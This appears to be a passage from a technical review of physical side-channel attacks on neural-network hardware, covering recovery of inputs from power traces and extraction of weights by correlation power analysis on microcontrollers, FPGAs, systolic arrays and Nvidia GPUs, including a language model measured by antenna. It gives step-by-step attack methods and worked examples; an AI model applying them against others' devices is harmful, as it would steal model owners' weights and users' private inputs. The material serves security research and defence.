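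The victim was a version of LeNet with four-bit instead of one-bit activations. The researchers built its accelerator with FINN, a publicly available design tool, and placed five sensors around it. They trained the generator on one board in an ordinary office and attacked another board in a climate chamber. They also recompiled the victim's design, which moved its circuits on the chip. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had profiled and attacked the same board.

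On 10,000 new digits, LeNet recognised 96.4% of the generated images, compared with 98.7% of the originals. Recognition was still 94.6% when the victim's board was at 70°C, and 92.8% when the victim network had different weights from the one used for profiling. On a larger FPGA, it fell to 55.1%, or 73.0% when the attackers profiled and attacked the same board. On Fashion-MNIST, recognition was 65.0% at best, compared with 88.0% for the originals. Meyers's conference poster on the same research, *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, reports that a single trace of each input was enough.

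*Talking Traces* applies the same idea to one-second recordings of single spoken words from a set of 35. The victim network received each recording as a spectrogram, an image of 80 by 81 points that shows which frequencies are present at each moment. One network made a rough spectrogram from the trace, and a second, a diffusion model, refined it. The victim network recognised 81.0% of the spectrograms recovered from single traces, compared with 92.2% of the originals and 2.9% for random guessing. A listener could understand the words when the recovered spectrograms were converted back to sound. When the victim network took the sound wave directly as input, recognition reached only 35.8%. Here too, the attacker knows the victim network's weights.

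| Attack | Inputs | Recordings of each input | Known inputs for profiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, silhouette | Digits | One | None | 81.6% recognised |
| Wei and colleagues, profiled | Digits | Nine, one per kernel | 300 | 89.8% recognised |
| Moini and colleagues | Digits | 3,000 to 6,000 | None | Correlation of 0.72 to 0.79 |
| *Power2Picture* | Digits; clothing | One | 60,000 | 96.4%; 65.0% recognised |
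| *Talking Traces* | Spoken words | One | About 85,000 | 81.0% recognised |

### What comes from the trace and what from training

*Power2Picture* did better than Wei and colleagues' lookup table on recognition but much worse on pixel accuracy. Its pixels were off by an average of about 30 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 1.65 for the lookup table. Its generator learned how digits usually look from 60,000 examples, so it can draw a clean 7 even if the trace contains only enough information to suggest a 7. If the classifier recognizes the result as a 7, the recovery counts as a success, even if the user's 7 looked quite different.

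A generator can get a perfect recognition score just by identifying which of ten digits the user submitted. Revealing the category can still be a serious breach of privacy, for instance if the categories are "malignant" and "benign", but it reveals less than recovering the picture. *Power2Picture* probably recovers more than the category, as its images have an average structural similarity of 0.62 to the originals. This index compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. But two different 7s are also similar to each other, so it would be useful to compare that score with the similarity between the originals and a typical digit of the same kind.

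The speech attack gives better evidence, because Meyers tested it on words that were missing from the training data. In each of seven experiments, the researchers left five of the 35 words out of training, then tested the attack on all 35. Average recognition fell to 74.4%, but that average includes the 30 words used in training. If the attack recognised those about 81% of the time, as before, it must have recognised roughly a third of the omitted words. That is far above chance, so the trace carries information about the sound itself, but the drop from 81% suggests that much of the attack's success depends on training with the same words.

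The diffusion model also raised recognition from 75.8% to 81.0% by filling in patterns typical of speech. It receives the rough spectrogram but not the power trace, so it cannot extract anything further from the measurement.

Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, measured the two contributions separately for colour photographs. Their victim circuit computed one filter from the first layer of VGG-19, a standard image classifier. When it processed red, green and blue together, the sensor readings gave only a grey image, which the researchers passed to a colouring program. The program essentially invented plausible-looking colours. Across five photographs, the average similarity to the originals was 0.417 both before and after colouring.

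When the circuit processed the three colours one after another, the researchers could recover each colour from the trace, but similarity to the original photographs averaged 0.43 at best. Shrinking the photographs to the attack's resolution and enlarging them again gave 0.78, so most of the loss came from the measurement rather than the low resolution.

Etim and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise photographs from the Hamming weights of their pixels. Given exact Hamming weights computed in software, the best classifier chose the correct category, out of 1,000, for 74% of 50,000 photographs. They had sensor measurements for only nine photographs. No classifier identified more than four of these, and none identified any of the three with low contrast. Accurate Hamming weights would thus reveal a good deal about an ordinary photograph, but the sensor could not yet measure them accurately.

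These results also required favourable conditions. The researchers amplified the victim's signal and slowed the victim to 25 MHz, whereas cloud accelerators typically run at 100 to 300 MHz. They left out the rest of the network, whose activity would have added noise. Recording one colour image took about 33 minutes, mostly spent transferring data, and the victim had to process the same image more than once.

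### Who could take the measurement

The attacks with on-chip sensors assume that the attacker and the victim share an FPGA, but Amazon gives each FPGA to one customer at a time, both in its older F1 service and in F2, which replaced it as the current generation in December 2024. For the test on F1, Moini and colleagues rented the whole chip and loaded both the attacker's and the victim's circuits themselves. They therefore showed that the signal can still be measured on cloud hardware, but not that one customer could spy on another. Researchers have proposed ways of sharing FPGAs to make better use of them, and Etim and colleagues describe their attack as relevant if providers adopt these.

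A hidden sensor could also reach the chip inside a component bought from another firm, as Moini and colleagues point out. Companies often build FPGA designs partly from such components, and this route would work on a chip with a single user. The sensor would still need a signal that an inference is starting. In the Karlsruhe experiments, this came from the accelerator's own control signals, though Meyers notes that the visible voltage drop at the start could serve as a trigger.

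An attacker with physical access needs neither a shared chip nor a hidden sensor. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed input images from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Coral Edge TPU, the chip whose layer settings Kurian and colleagues had read a year earlier. They combined profiling with a generative network, much as in *Power2Picture*, and recovered images from several network architectures. This extends input recovery from researchers' own FPGA designs to a commercial accelerator, of a type that Wei and colleagues had thought their own method could not attack. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) applies electromagnetic attacks on small devices to the text that language models process.

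## Recovering weights by correlation: the method and its first demonstration

The standard technique for recovering weights is correlation power analysis (CPA), which was first used to attack ciphers and works on electromagnetic signals as well as power. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the signal should change from one input to the next if the guess is right, and checks the prediction against the measurements. In 2019 Batina and colleagues used CPA to extract the weights of neural networks running on two microcontrollers.

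### The method step by step

The attacker needs to know the inputs, the structure of the layer and the order in which the chip does the multiplications. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Run the network on many different inputs and record a trace for each.
2. List the values that the first weight could have.
3. For each candidate, calculate the partial sum the chip would have reached on each input.
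4. Turn each partial sum into a predicted signal with a leakage model.
5. Correlate the predictions with the readings taken when the chip stored that sum.
6. Keep the candidate with the highest correlation and move on to the next weight.

For the third step, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, write the partial sum as

z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0

where w(i) is the weight under attack and x(i) the input it multiplies. The predicted signal is either the Hamming weight of the new sum, HW(z(i+1)), or the Hamming distance between the old sum and the new one, HW(z(i) ⊕ z(i+1)). The symbol ⊕ stands for an operation that puts a 1 wherever two values have different bits.

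For the fifth step, the attacker uses Pearson's correlation coefficient. Kurian and colleagues used the same coefficient to match templates on the Edge TPU, but they compared samples along one trace, whereas CPA compares a candidate's predictions for many inputs with the readings taken at the same instant in each trace. An attacker who doesn't know the exact instant can repeat the calculation for every sample and look for a peak in the correlation.

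Correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts a single bit adds or how much power the rest of the chip uses. The signal may even fall as the number of 1 bits rises, so attackers usually rank candidates by the absolute value of the correlation. On the board used in *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026), the five most informative samples all had negative correlations, between −0.74 and −0.93.

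### A worked example

Suppose an attacker runs a network five times, with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 as a neuron's first input, and knows that the first weight is 3, 5 or 6. The true weight is 3. The running total starts at zero, so the first partial sum is the first input times the first weight. The five readings, in arbitrary units, are 10.3, 9.6, 10.4, 13.8 and 11.9.

| Candidate | Products | Hamming weights | Correlation with the readings |
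|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.98 |

The attacker can rule out 5 because it would produce the strongest signal for the third input, but the strongest reading came from the fourth. Real readings are much noisier, so an attack needs hundreds or thousands of them.

But 3 and 6 get the same score. Every product for 6 is double the product for 3, and doubling a whole number in binary only adds a 0 at the end. For example, 15 (1111) becomes 30 (11110), and the number of 1 bits stays the same. More inputs would therefore not help. The Hamming distance would not help either, because doubling two values shifts the bits that differ without changing how many there are.

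The next partial sum can distinguish 3 from 6 as the first weight. Suppose the second weight is 5, the attacker has the same three candidates for it, and the second inputs in the five runs are 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1. The attacker tests both 3 and 6 with every candidate for the second weight. For simplicity, suppose the signal now follows the Hamming weight exactly.

| First weight | Second weight | Hamming weights of the partial sums | Correlation with the signal |
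|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2, 4, 2, 3, 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 5 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 3 | 2, 3, 3, 2, 4 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 5 | 3, 4, 4, 2, 5 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 6 | 2, 4, 2, 3, 2 | 0.38 |

Adding the second product breaks the exact doubling. In the first run, 3 + 5 is 8 (1000), which has one 1 bit, while 6 + 5 is 11 (1011), which has three. A first weight of 6 could produce the same signal only if the second weight were 10, which isn't on the list. If the second weight had been 3, the attacker would have had to go on to the third weight, because the pairs 3, 3 and 6, 6 give identical predictions.

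Many networks store their weights as floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent (a power of two) and a mantissa (the significant digits). In this format, 3 is 1.5 × 2¹ and 6 is 1.5 × 2², so they differ only in the exponent. This makes them distinguishable in principle, but only barely. Qaiss and colleagues simulated attacks on the first weight of each sum and compared the true weight with the strongest wrong candidate that differed from it only in the exponent. In at least 98% of cases, the Hamming weights of the products computed with the two weights differed by 0 or 1. Adding the next product usually spreads the difference to the mantissa too.

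Fillo and colleagues met the same problem in measurements on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They tried to recover all 32 bits of a single weight, 1.43, with a profiled attack that compares readings with templates for each Hamming weight. When they searched from −2 to 2, the six best candidates were close to the weight itself, its negative, and a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it. In one series of traces that was harder than most, the true weight outscored its 1,024 nearest floating-point neighbours after seven traces, but the attack kept choosing 1/256 of the weight until it had 446 traces. Across 100 trials with randomly chosen traces, the attack found the exact weight 99% of the time from 171 traces.

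### One weight and one layer at a time

Predicting a partial sum requires the previous sum, which depends on all the earlier weights in the same neuron, so an attacker has to recover the weights in the order the chip uses them. Horváth and colleagues explain that this also keeps the search manageable. If each of the nine weights in a 3-by-3 kernel has 1,000 candidates, there are 10²⁷ possible kernels, but an attacker who recovers one weight at a time has to test only 9,000 candidates.

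The method also needs known inputs, and at first the attacker knows only the first layer's inputs. Once they have that layer's weights, biases and activation function, they can calculate its outputs for every recorded run. These outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the attacker can repeat the process there. If the traces cover the whole computation, the same recordings work for every layer.

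The drawback is that a wrong weight makes every prediction that depends on it wrong. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) call this the snowball effect in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*. How much it matters in deep networks depends partly on how floating-point arithmetic rounds its results.

### The attack on two microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues imagined an attacker who legally buys a device, can give it random inputs and wants to copy the network inside. They assumed the maker had blocked reading the program directly from the chip but had not protected it against side-channel attacks. The attacker does not know the network's architecture at the start.

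They developed the attack on an ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit chip chosen partly because it gives clean measurements, then moved to a 32-bit Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz. In both cases, they held a small electromagnetic probe close to the opened chip and aligned the traces using signals that marked the start and end of the computation.

Timing revealed the activation function, the nonlinear step at the end of each neuron. The researchers timed four common functions on 2,000 random inputs each. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds. Softmax, which turns a network's final outputs into probabilities, took between 724 and 877. Sigmoid and tanh were harder to tell apart because they averaged 189 and 185 microseconds. But tanh sometimes finished in 52 microseconds, while sigmoid never took less than 152, and only tanh's timings were symmetrical for positive and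 negative inputs.

Each neuron appeared in the trace as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function, so Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye in networks with up to three hidden layers of five or six neurons each. The boundaries between layers were less clear, so they used CPA to find those too. They tried to recover a neuron's weights twice, first assuming that its inputs were the network's own inputs and then assuming that they were the outputs of neurons already recovered. The correct assumption gave the higher correlation.

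To find the weights, the attack targeted each product rather than the running sum. The chip has to store the result of a multiplication however it computes it, which gives the attacker a predictable moment to look for. The 8-bit chip stores a 32-bit product as four bytes, each of which gave its own signal and could be attacked in turn. The first byte holds the sign and most of the exponent. The second holds the last bit of the exponent and the seven most significant bits of the mantissa. The other two affect the value only slightly. Attacking the bytes separately also helps distinguish 3 from 6, which have the same mantissa but different exponents.

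The researchers assumed that every weight lay between −5 and 5 and, in their first tests, tried values 0.01 apart. This left 1,000 candidates, or 500 magnitudes before the sign was determined, instead of the roughly four billion possible 32-bit patterns. *SCA Strikes Back*, a later summary by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, reports that identifying a weight took about 200 traces. The Cortex-M3 needed twice as many traces as the simpler chip, but collecting the extra ones took less than a minute.

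For a weight of 0.89, the candidate with the highest correlation was 0.890625. Batina and colleagues were testing only the top seven bits of the mantissa, and 0.890625 is the closest value to 0.89 that seven bits can express, so the result was as precise as the test allowed. They argued that a neural network can be easier to attack than a cipher because it tolerates small errors in the recovered weights.

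### The recovered networks

They then tried the attack on three larger networks, all on the Cortex-M3, and compared each recovered network's accuracy with the original's.

| Network | Task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Analysing power traces from a cipher | 60.90% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.16% | 98.15% |
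| Three convolutional, three pooling and one fully connected layer | Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The first network took 9.8 milliseconds to process an input, and a trace of the whole run contained about 4.6 million samples. To reduce noise, Batina and colleagues averaged ten recordings for each trace, which brought the measurement time to just over a second. They also recorded only two neighbouring layers at a time and had to realign the traces for each neuron. In the digit network, the average error in a weight was about 0.0025.

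The convolutional network was closer to a real product because it ran on CMSIS-NN, a library made for neural networks on Cortex-M chips. It was also much harder to attack. Its weights were 8-bit numbers, and the library kept each product in a larger temporary variable. Targeting that variable gave a correlation of only about 0.1 for the correct weight, which took around 50,000 traces to stand out. When the program converted the product to eight bits immediately, the correlation rose to about 0.34 and 10,000 traces were enough.

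The accuracies in the table show that small errors in the weights hardly affected the networks' performance, but they are weaker evidence that measurements recovered every weight. The digit network takes 784 pixels as input and has about 279,000 weights. Batina and colleagues write that they followed the same procedure as on the small networks and had no additional difficulty. But a later review by Horváth and colleagues, which Batina co-wrote, cited the study as an example of work that extracted the first layer and hypothesised that the other layers could be extracted too.

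Joud and colleagues also note that the 2019 paper does not explain how to recover biases, which an attacker needs to calculate a neuron's output. They add that it gives few details of how the method changed for the 32-bit chip or scaled from one weight to a complete network, and that its code is not available. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), no published work had fully described how to recover a weight's sign and exponent.

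### What a closer repeat found

Joud and colleagues set out to recover weights much more precisely on a Cortex-M7, a faster microcontroller with dedicated circuits for floating-point arithmetic. They left the chip's packaging on. They began with the exponent and the top eight bits of the mantissa, kept the best few candidates, and then searched smaller and smaller intervals around each one. From 3,000 traces, each an average of 50 recordings, they recovered the four weights of a neuron with errors below 0.0000004. Because the attack used the running sum, it also showed that the step from one weight to the next works on real measurements.

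They then attacked a network with five hidden layers and recovered all 64 of its weights to within 0.00001. However, they had built this network for the test, with only positive weights and no biases, and had not trained it.

Signs and biases were harder to recover. In many networks, the inputs to later layers come from ReLU and are never negative, so a nonzero product always has the same sign as its weight. Changing that sign flips one bit in every nonzero product, which shifts all the predictions by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. Joud and colleagues instead looked at how the running sum changed. If two successive weights have the same sign, the second product increases the sum's magnitude, and if they have opposite signs, it first pulls the sum towards zero. This gives each weight's sign relative to the first weight's, and the ReLU output then shows which of the two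 possible sets of signs is right. In simulations with little noise, the method recovered every sign correctly in 78.8% of neurons.

Biases were even harder to recover. In another simulation, the attack recovered 96.8% of weights to within 0.001 but only 35.8% of biases, counting only those whose sign it got right. The chip adds the bias to a total that may already be much larger, so the bias can have little effect on the stored result. If the chip starts its running total from the bias instead of zero, the attacker cannot apply the method directly, because they have to find the bias before any of the weights.

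### Why a microcontroller is an easier target

Batina and colleagues' attack depended on the chip computing products one after another, so each had its own place in the trace. This let them count neurons by eye and attack each multiplication separately. The signal from their chips also followed the Hamming weight, so they had to predict only one value at a time.

Slow, flexible software also helped the attack. The activation functions were ordinary program code whose running time depended on the input, so their timing revealed which function was used. Joud and colleagues removed this clue by writing a version of ReLU that always takes the same time. An accelerator may also avoid input-dependent timing by calculating the function in a dedicated circuit with a fixed delay.

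Batina and colleagues expected their method to work on FPGAs and GPUs, given a suitable leakage model and more measurements. Parallelism was a bigger obstacle than the leakage model, because an accelerator computes many products at once and each reading mixes them.

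## Recovering weights when many operations run at once

An attacker testing one weight can predict only the multiplications that use it, and the others running at the same time act as noise. How much this hinders CPA depends on how many multiplications run together and on what they have in common.

### How small one weight's share is

Suppose n multipliers run at the same time, contribute equally to the power and process unrelated data. An attacker who could predict one multiplier's contribution perfectly would find that it correlates with the total power by only

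ρ = 1/√n

With 16 multipliers the correlation is 0.25, and with 1,024 it is about 0.03. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is proportional to n in this simple model. An attack that takes 200 traces with one multiplier would take about 200,000 with 1,024. That is slow but feasible, since an oscilloscope can record that many in a day or so. An attacker may also be able to reduce n by holding an electromagnetic probe over one part of the chip.

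Some of the first weight attacks on FPGAs had an easier problem because they targeted binarized networks, where each weight is either +1 or −1. Most accelerators use weights of at least 8 bits, so the attacker must distinguish at least 256 candidates per weight instead of two. One of the early attacks on binarized networks, by Dubey and colleagues, targeted a design with up to 1,024 parallel additions. The same group later showed, in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, that a sensor circuit on the FPGA could replace the physical probe.

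### Systolic arrays

Google's TPU and similar chips do the multiplications in a systolic array, a grid of processing elements that each hold one weight. Inputs enter from one side and move across the grid by one element per clock cycle, while partial sums move down. A column of three elements with the weights 5, −4 and 2 could compute the neuron from the first section. For the inputs 3, 2 and 1, the top element computes 15 and passes it down, the middle one adds −8 and passes on 7, and the bottom one adds 2 to give 9. While the middle element is computing the 7, the top one is already processing the next set of inputs.

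The attacker therefore has to predict different register changes than on a microcontroller, where successive partial sums of one neuron may overwrite each other. Here, each element's register holds the same step of the sum for each set of inputs in turn. If the next set begins with 1, the top register changes from 15 (1111) to 5 (0101), and two bits flip.

*Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues, 2021) extends a conference paper from the year before. The team built two 3-by-3 arrays on an FPGA, one like the TPU's and one wavefront array, an older type in which the sums stay in place while the weights and inputs move. Each held nine 8-bit weights. The attacker knew the hardware design and everything about the network except its weights, and could submit any input.

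In both arrays the hardware uses each weight with three different inputs, so the researchers had three chances to recover it. Ordinary CPA often gave half the true value for a column's first weight, because a weight and its double are hard to distinguish, as with 3 and 6. An error there spread down the column, so that 22, 46 and 73 came out as 11, 23 and 36. The researchers therefore kept the few best candidates for the first weight, continued the attack with each, and chose the combination with the highest correlation at the end. Keeping four candidates takes 2,304 correlation tests per column, while testing every combination of three weights would take nearly 17 million.

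The method recovered all nine weights from the wavefront array with 20,000 traces. On the TPU-type array, with 50,000 traces, it determined six of the nine. Of three attempts at the remaining column, one gave the correct weights and two gave exactly a quarter of each value, so an attacker who chose the majority result would have been wrong.

### When the noise depends on the same inputs

The formula for ρ assumes that the other multipliers process unrelated data, which is often untrue in a systolic array. After an input contributes to a sum in one column, it moves to the next column while that sum moves down, so one input can affect sums in two columns in the same cycle.

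Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, tested how running many operations at once affects weight recovery. They used TPU-type arrays with 8-bit weights on an FPGA clocked at only 1.5 MHz. From a single column of three elements, they recovered all three weights with 20,000 traces. From a 3-by-3 array, they recovered only the column farthest from where the inputs enter, even with 460,000 traces.

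Repeating the attack on simulated traces without any noise still recovered only that column, so more measurements would not have helped. The power consumption of the other columns is partly correlated with that of the column under attack, which can give a wrong weight a higher correlation with the trace than the right one.

To get around this, Li and colleagues used a second, identical board whose weights they could set. After recovering the vulnerable column, they loaded its weights onto the second board, set all the others to zero, and recorded a trace for each of the original inputs. Subtracting these traces from the victim's removed that column's contribution and exposed the next one. After a second round, they had all nine weights. The middle column needed 40,000 traces from the victim, each with a matching trace from the second board. The other two columns needed 20,000 each.

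Yoshida and colleagues did better on their TPU-type array without a copy, so ordinary CPA can sometimes work despite the interference. The two groups used different boards, circuit layouts and weights, and nine weights are too few to show which of these made the difference. Both arrays are tiny compared with commercial ones such as the Edge TPU's, which Kurian and colleagues' measurements suggested is a 64 by 64 grid, or 4,096 elements.

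Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, looked for the point at which the attack stops working. In their design, each processing element belongs to a different neuron of a fully connected layer. All the elements multiply the same input by their own weights at the same time, so the power each one uses depends on that shared input.

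In noise-free simulations, the correlation for the correct weight fell quickly as the number of elements increased, then levelled off. For attacks on the eighth multiplication in each sum, it settled at about 0.39. This is higher than 1/√n for a large array, because the other elements' power is partly correlated with the target's. But their power is also correlated with the predictions for wrong weights, and with about 15 or more elements, a wrong weight had the highest correlation.

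The limit was lower on a real FPGA. Brosch and colleagues recovered two weights at once from about 20,000 traces with one element, but with eight elements they could not recover any weights from 100,000 traces. They had slowed the chip to 1 MHz because the power signals of neighbouring clock cycles overlap at higher speeds, so a chip running at normal speed would probably be harder to attack.

Brosch and colleagues conclude that designs of this kind with more than 15 elements need no masking against an attacker who measures the whole chip's power. However, their attacker predicts one element at a time and has no copy of the device. Li and colleagues' subtraction method shows that a copy can help when elements share inputs, although the method needs at least one column that the attacker can break first. A probe that picks up only a few elements would also avoid the limit.

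### A commercial FPGA accelerator

These experiments used the researchers' own arrays. Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked a commercial product, AMD-Xilinx's DPU, in *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP*. Customers load this accelerator onto an FPGA, but its design is encrypted, so the attackers first had to work out how it was organised. They used electromagnetic traces recorded while the accelerator ran at 320 MHz.

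Brosch and colleagues, who review the attack, report that it revealed the network's architecture and the weights of kernels in the first two layers. But it recovered weights only from kernels with one input channel and one output channel, and only when the attacker set every input except one to zero. A weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the sum, so these inputs largely remove the protection that parallelism gives the weights. Even a kernel with two channels was harder to attack. The experiment shows that a fast commercial accelerator gives off a usable signal, but it doesn't show that an attacker could recover an ordinary network's weights from that signal.

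### Threads, warps and a test for leakage

A GPU divides a layer's work among threads, each of which runs the same short program on different data. The chip groups the threads into warps of 32, which normally carry out each instruction together. The warps run on parts of the chip called streaming multiprocessors. In the GPUs that researchers have attacked to recover weights, each multiprocessor can issue instructions to four warps, or up to 128 threads, in every clock cycle. Newer Nvidia GPUs also contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices in response to a single instruction.

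The GPU's clock is not steady and its scheduler does not always start a warp at the same moment, so the same multiplication appears at slightly different times in different traces. The attacker also has to find the multiplication in each trace and line up the traces before CPA can work.

Researchers usually search for such moments with a leakage test called Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). They record one set of traces with a value held fixed and another in which the value changes at random, and keep everything else the same. For each point in time, they compare the two averages with Welch's t-test:

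t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average signals in the two sets, s₁² and s₂² their variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. By convention, a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. If the value under test had no effect at all, t would pass this threshold at about seven points in a million. A trace with 400,000 samples would therefore contain two or three false alarms on average.

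A genuine TVLA result means that the signal depends on the value in some way, but an attacker may still be unable to work out the value. Testing a weight this way also requires the ability to change it. TVLA is therefore useful for preparing an attack on a copy of the device or checking a product before sale, but it does not extract the weights itself.

### The first weights from a GPU

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2025) was the first attack to recover weights from a GPU. Earlier attacks had recovered only the model's architecture. It targeted the Jetson Nano, which has one streaming multiprocessor, and the Jetson Orin Nano, which has eight. Both are small Nvidia computers for devices such as cameras and drones.

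The attacker knows the network's architecture, has an identical board to practise on, and can open the victim's device. The researchers removed the heat sink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed an electromagnetic probe between capacitors next to it. Nvidia's TensorRT software chooses the fastest of several closed-source programs for each layer, so to find out what to predict, they translated the machine code back into readable instructions and checked the order in which it added the products. They used TVLA to find when each weight affected the signal.

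On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and each partial sum added one new weight. Assuming every weight lay between −5 and 5 left about 35,000 candidates for each. The number of traces needed varied widely between weights, but 20 million were always enough. Recording them took ten days, aligning them took another day or two, and the analysis took six minutes per weight.

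On the Orin Nano, the weights were 8-bit integers, and a single instruction added four products to the running total. An attacker would normally have to guess all four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. In the first layer, the researchers avoided this by using single-channel images, so each instruction used only one weight. They needed 300,000 traces on average and three million at most.

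Processing 16 images together instead of one increased the number of threads from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough to recover the weights. Most of the extra threads wait to run, so they lengthen the computation without adding much noise at any one moment.

The network was a version of EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier with millions of parameters. Horvath and colleagues list 9,564 recovered parameters from its first two convolutional layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from the first layer on the Orin Nano. But they also describe extracting "a kernel" from these layers, and they give detailed results for only a handful of weights and biases, so it is unclear how many of the 9,564 they recovered one by one. Recovering all of them at six minutes each would take one computer about 40 days, though the work is easy to divide among several.

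The architecture was real, but the weights and inputs were random. Random weights are convenient for testing whether the signal exists, but the experiment did not show that an attacker could copy a working classifier. In a separate test on a fully connected layer with 8-bit weights, the researchers set three of every four inputs to zero, much as Gongye and colleagues had done, and again needed about 300,000 traces. All the neurons in such a layer receive the same inputs, so an attacker can use the same traces to recover the weights of every neuron.

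### Using the whole warp as the signal

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Batina and three co-authors tested the Orin Nano again, this time with software that used the Tensor Cores and with the chip running at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so they photographed the chip's internal structure with an infrared camera and placed the probe near the registers where the Tensor Cores store their results.

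In this network, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies 16 different sets of inputs by the same weights. Predicting only one of the 16 results would leave the other 15 as noise. But they all depend on the same weight, so a guess about it predicts every one of them. The researchers therefore added the predictions together:

P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

where HD is the Hamming distance, and each s and s′ are the old and new values in one register. If the 16 contributions are equally strong and unrelated, adding them makes the predictable part of the signal four times as large compared with the remaining noise. By the same reasoning as for ρ, the attacker then needs about a sixteenth as many traces.

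In the case that Brosch and colleagues studied, the processing elements shared an input but had different weights, so the attacker could not predict the other elements' activity without guessing their weights as well. When parallel operations instead share a weight and have different, known inputs, each one gives the attacker more information about that weight.

The network also uses each weight several times as the kernel moves over the image. To combine two of these moments, the researchers added their predictions, then added the two readings from the trace and squared the result. With the probe at a good position, combining three moments ranked the correct value of one weight first after just over 10,000 traces. Not every probe position picks up three usable moments.

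The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a network with two convolutional layers. Each register's value depended on four weights, so the attacker isolated each weight by setting the inputs for the other three to zero. An attacker who couldn't control the inputs would have to guess all four weights at once, which the researchers expected to require more traces.

It is unclear how many traces the summed predictions required on average without combining moments, because *Kraken* gives both 300,000 and 100,000 in neighbouring sentences. The larger figure matches the earlier average for the Orin Nano in *BarraCUDA*, so it may be a misplaced comparison. If 100,000 is right, the new method needed a third as many traces as the earlier one, on a faster chip with more parallel hardware; if 300,000 is right, it needed the same number. *Kraken* also contrasts its result with the "millions"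 of traces in the earlier work, but that figure describes the 16-bit attack on the Jetson Nano and the hardest weights on the Orin Nano, not the average 8-bit weight.

| Study | Device | Weights recovered | Traces | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues | Two 3×3 arrays on an FPGA | All 9; 6 of 9 for certain | 20,000; 50,000 | Known hardware design |
| Li and colleagues | 3×3 array on an FPGA | All 9 | 40,000, plus recordings from a copy | A copy with weights the attacker could set |
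| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters listed, from two layers | Up to 20 million | A copy for finding the right moments |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 listed, from one layer | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | Images with one channel |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano with Tensor Cores | 288, from one layer | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | Three of every four inputs set to zero |

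### A language model measured from a metre away

All these attacks on GPUs and FPGAs needed access to the board. For the second part of *Kraken*, the researchers used an antenna and a radio receiver to measure an unmodified RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with about a billion weights. They placed the antenna 25 centimetres from the chip with the computer's glass panel removed, and then a metre away with glass in between.

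The researchers could read some information directly from the trace, without statistical analysis. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and runs through all its layers once for each token, so the researchers could count the tokens. They could also see that larger batches took longer.

They then used TVLA to look for signs of individual data values. With 50,000 traces, they showed that the signal depended on the inputs. With 300,000 traces, they showed that it also changed with a single weight in the first layer. For these tests, they filled each batch with 32 or 128 copies of the same input, which strengthens the effect of any one weight. The weight tests detected leakage but did not recover a weight.

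Recovering weights took a separate experiment that gave the attacker much more help. It targeted weights in three matrices of the model's first attention layer, which relates each token to the others. Each result the GPU stores there combines eight weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven and had to find only the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. They recorded two million traces from a metre away, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs.

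The correct value ranked first for the weight in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. A random ordering would put the correct value in the top twelve only about once in 425 attempts, so the signal almost certainly carried information about the weights. But the attack identified only one of these three weights outright, and an attacker would not normally know the other seven in each group. At 25 centimetres without the glass, the results were better with half as many traces.

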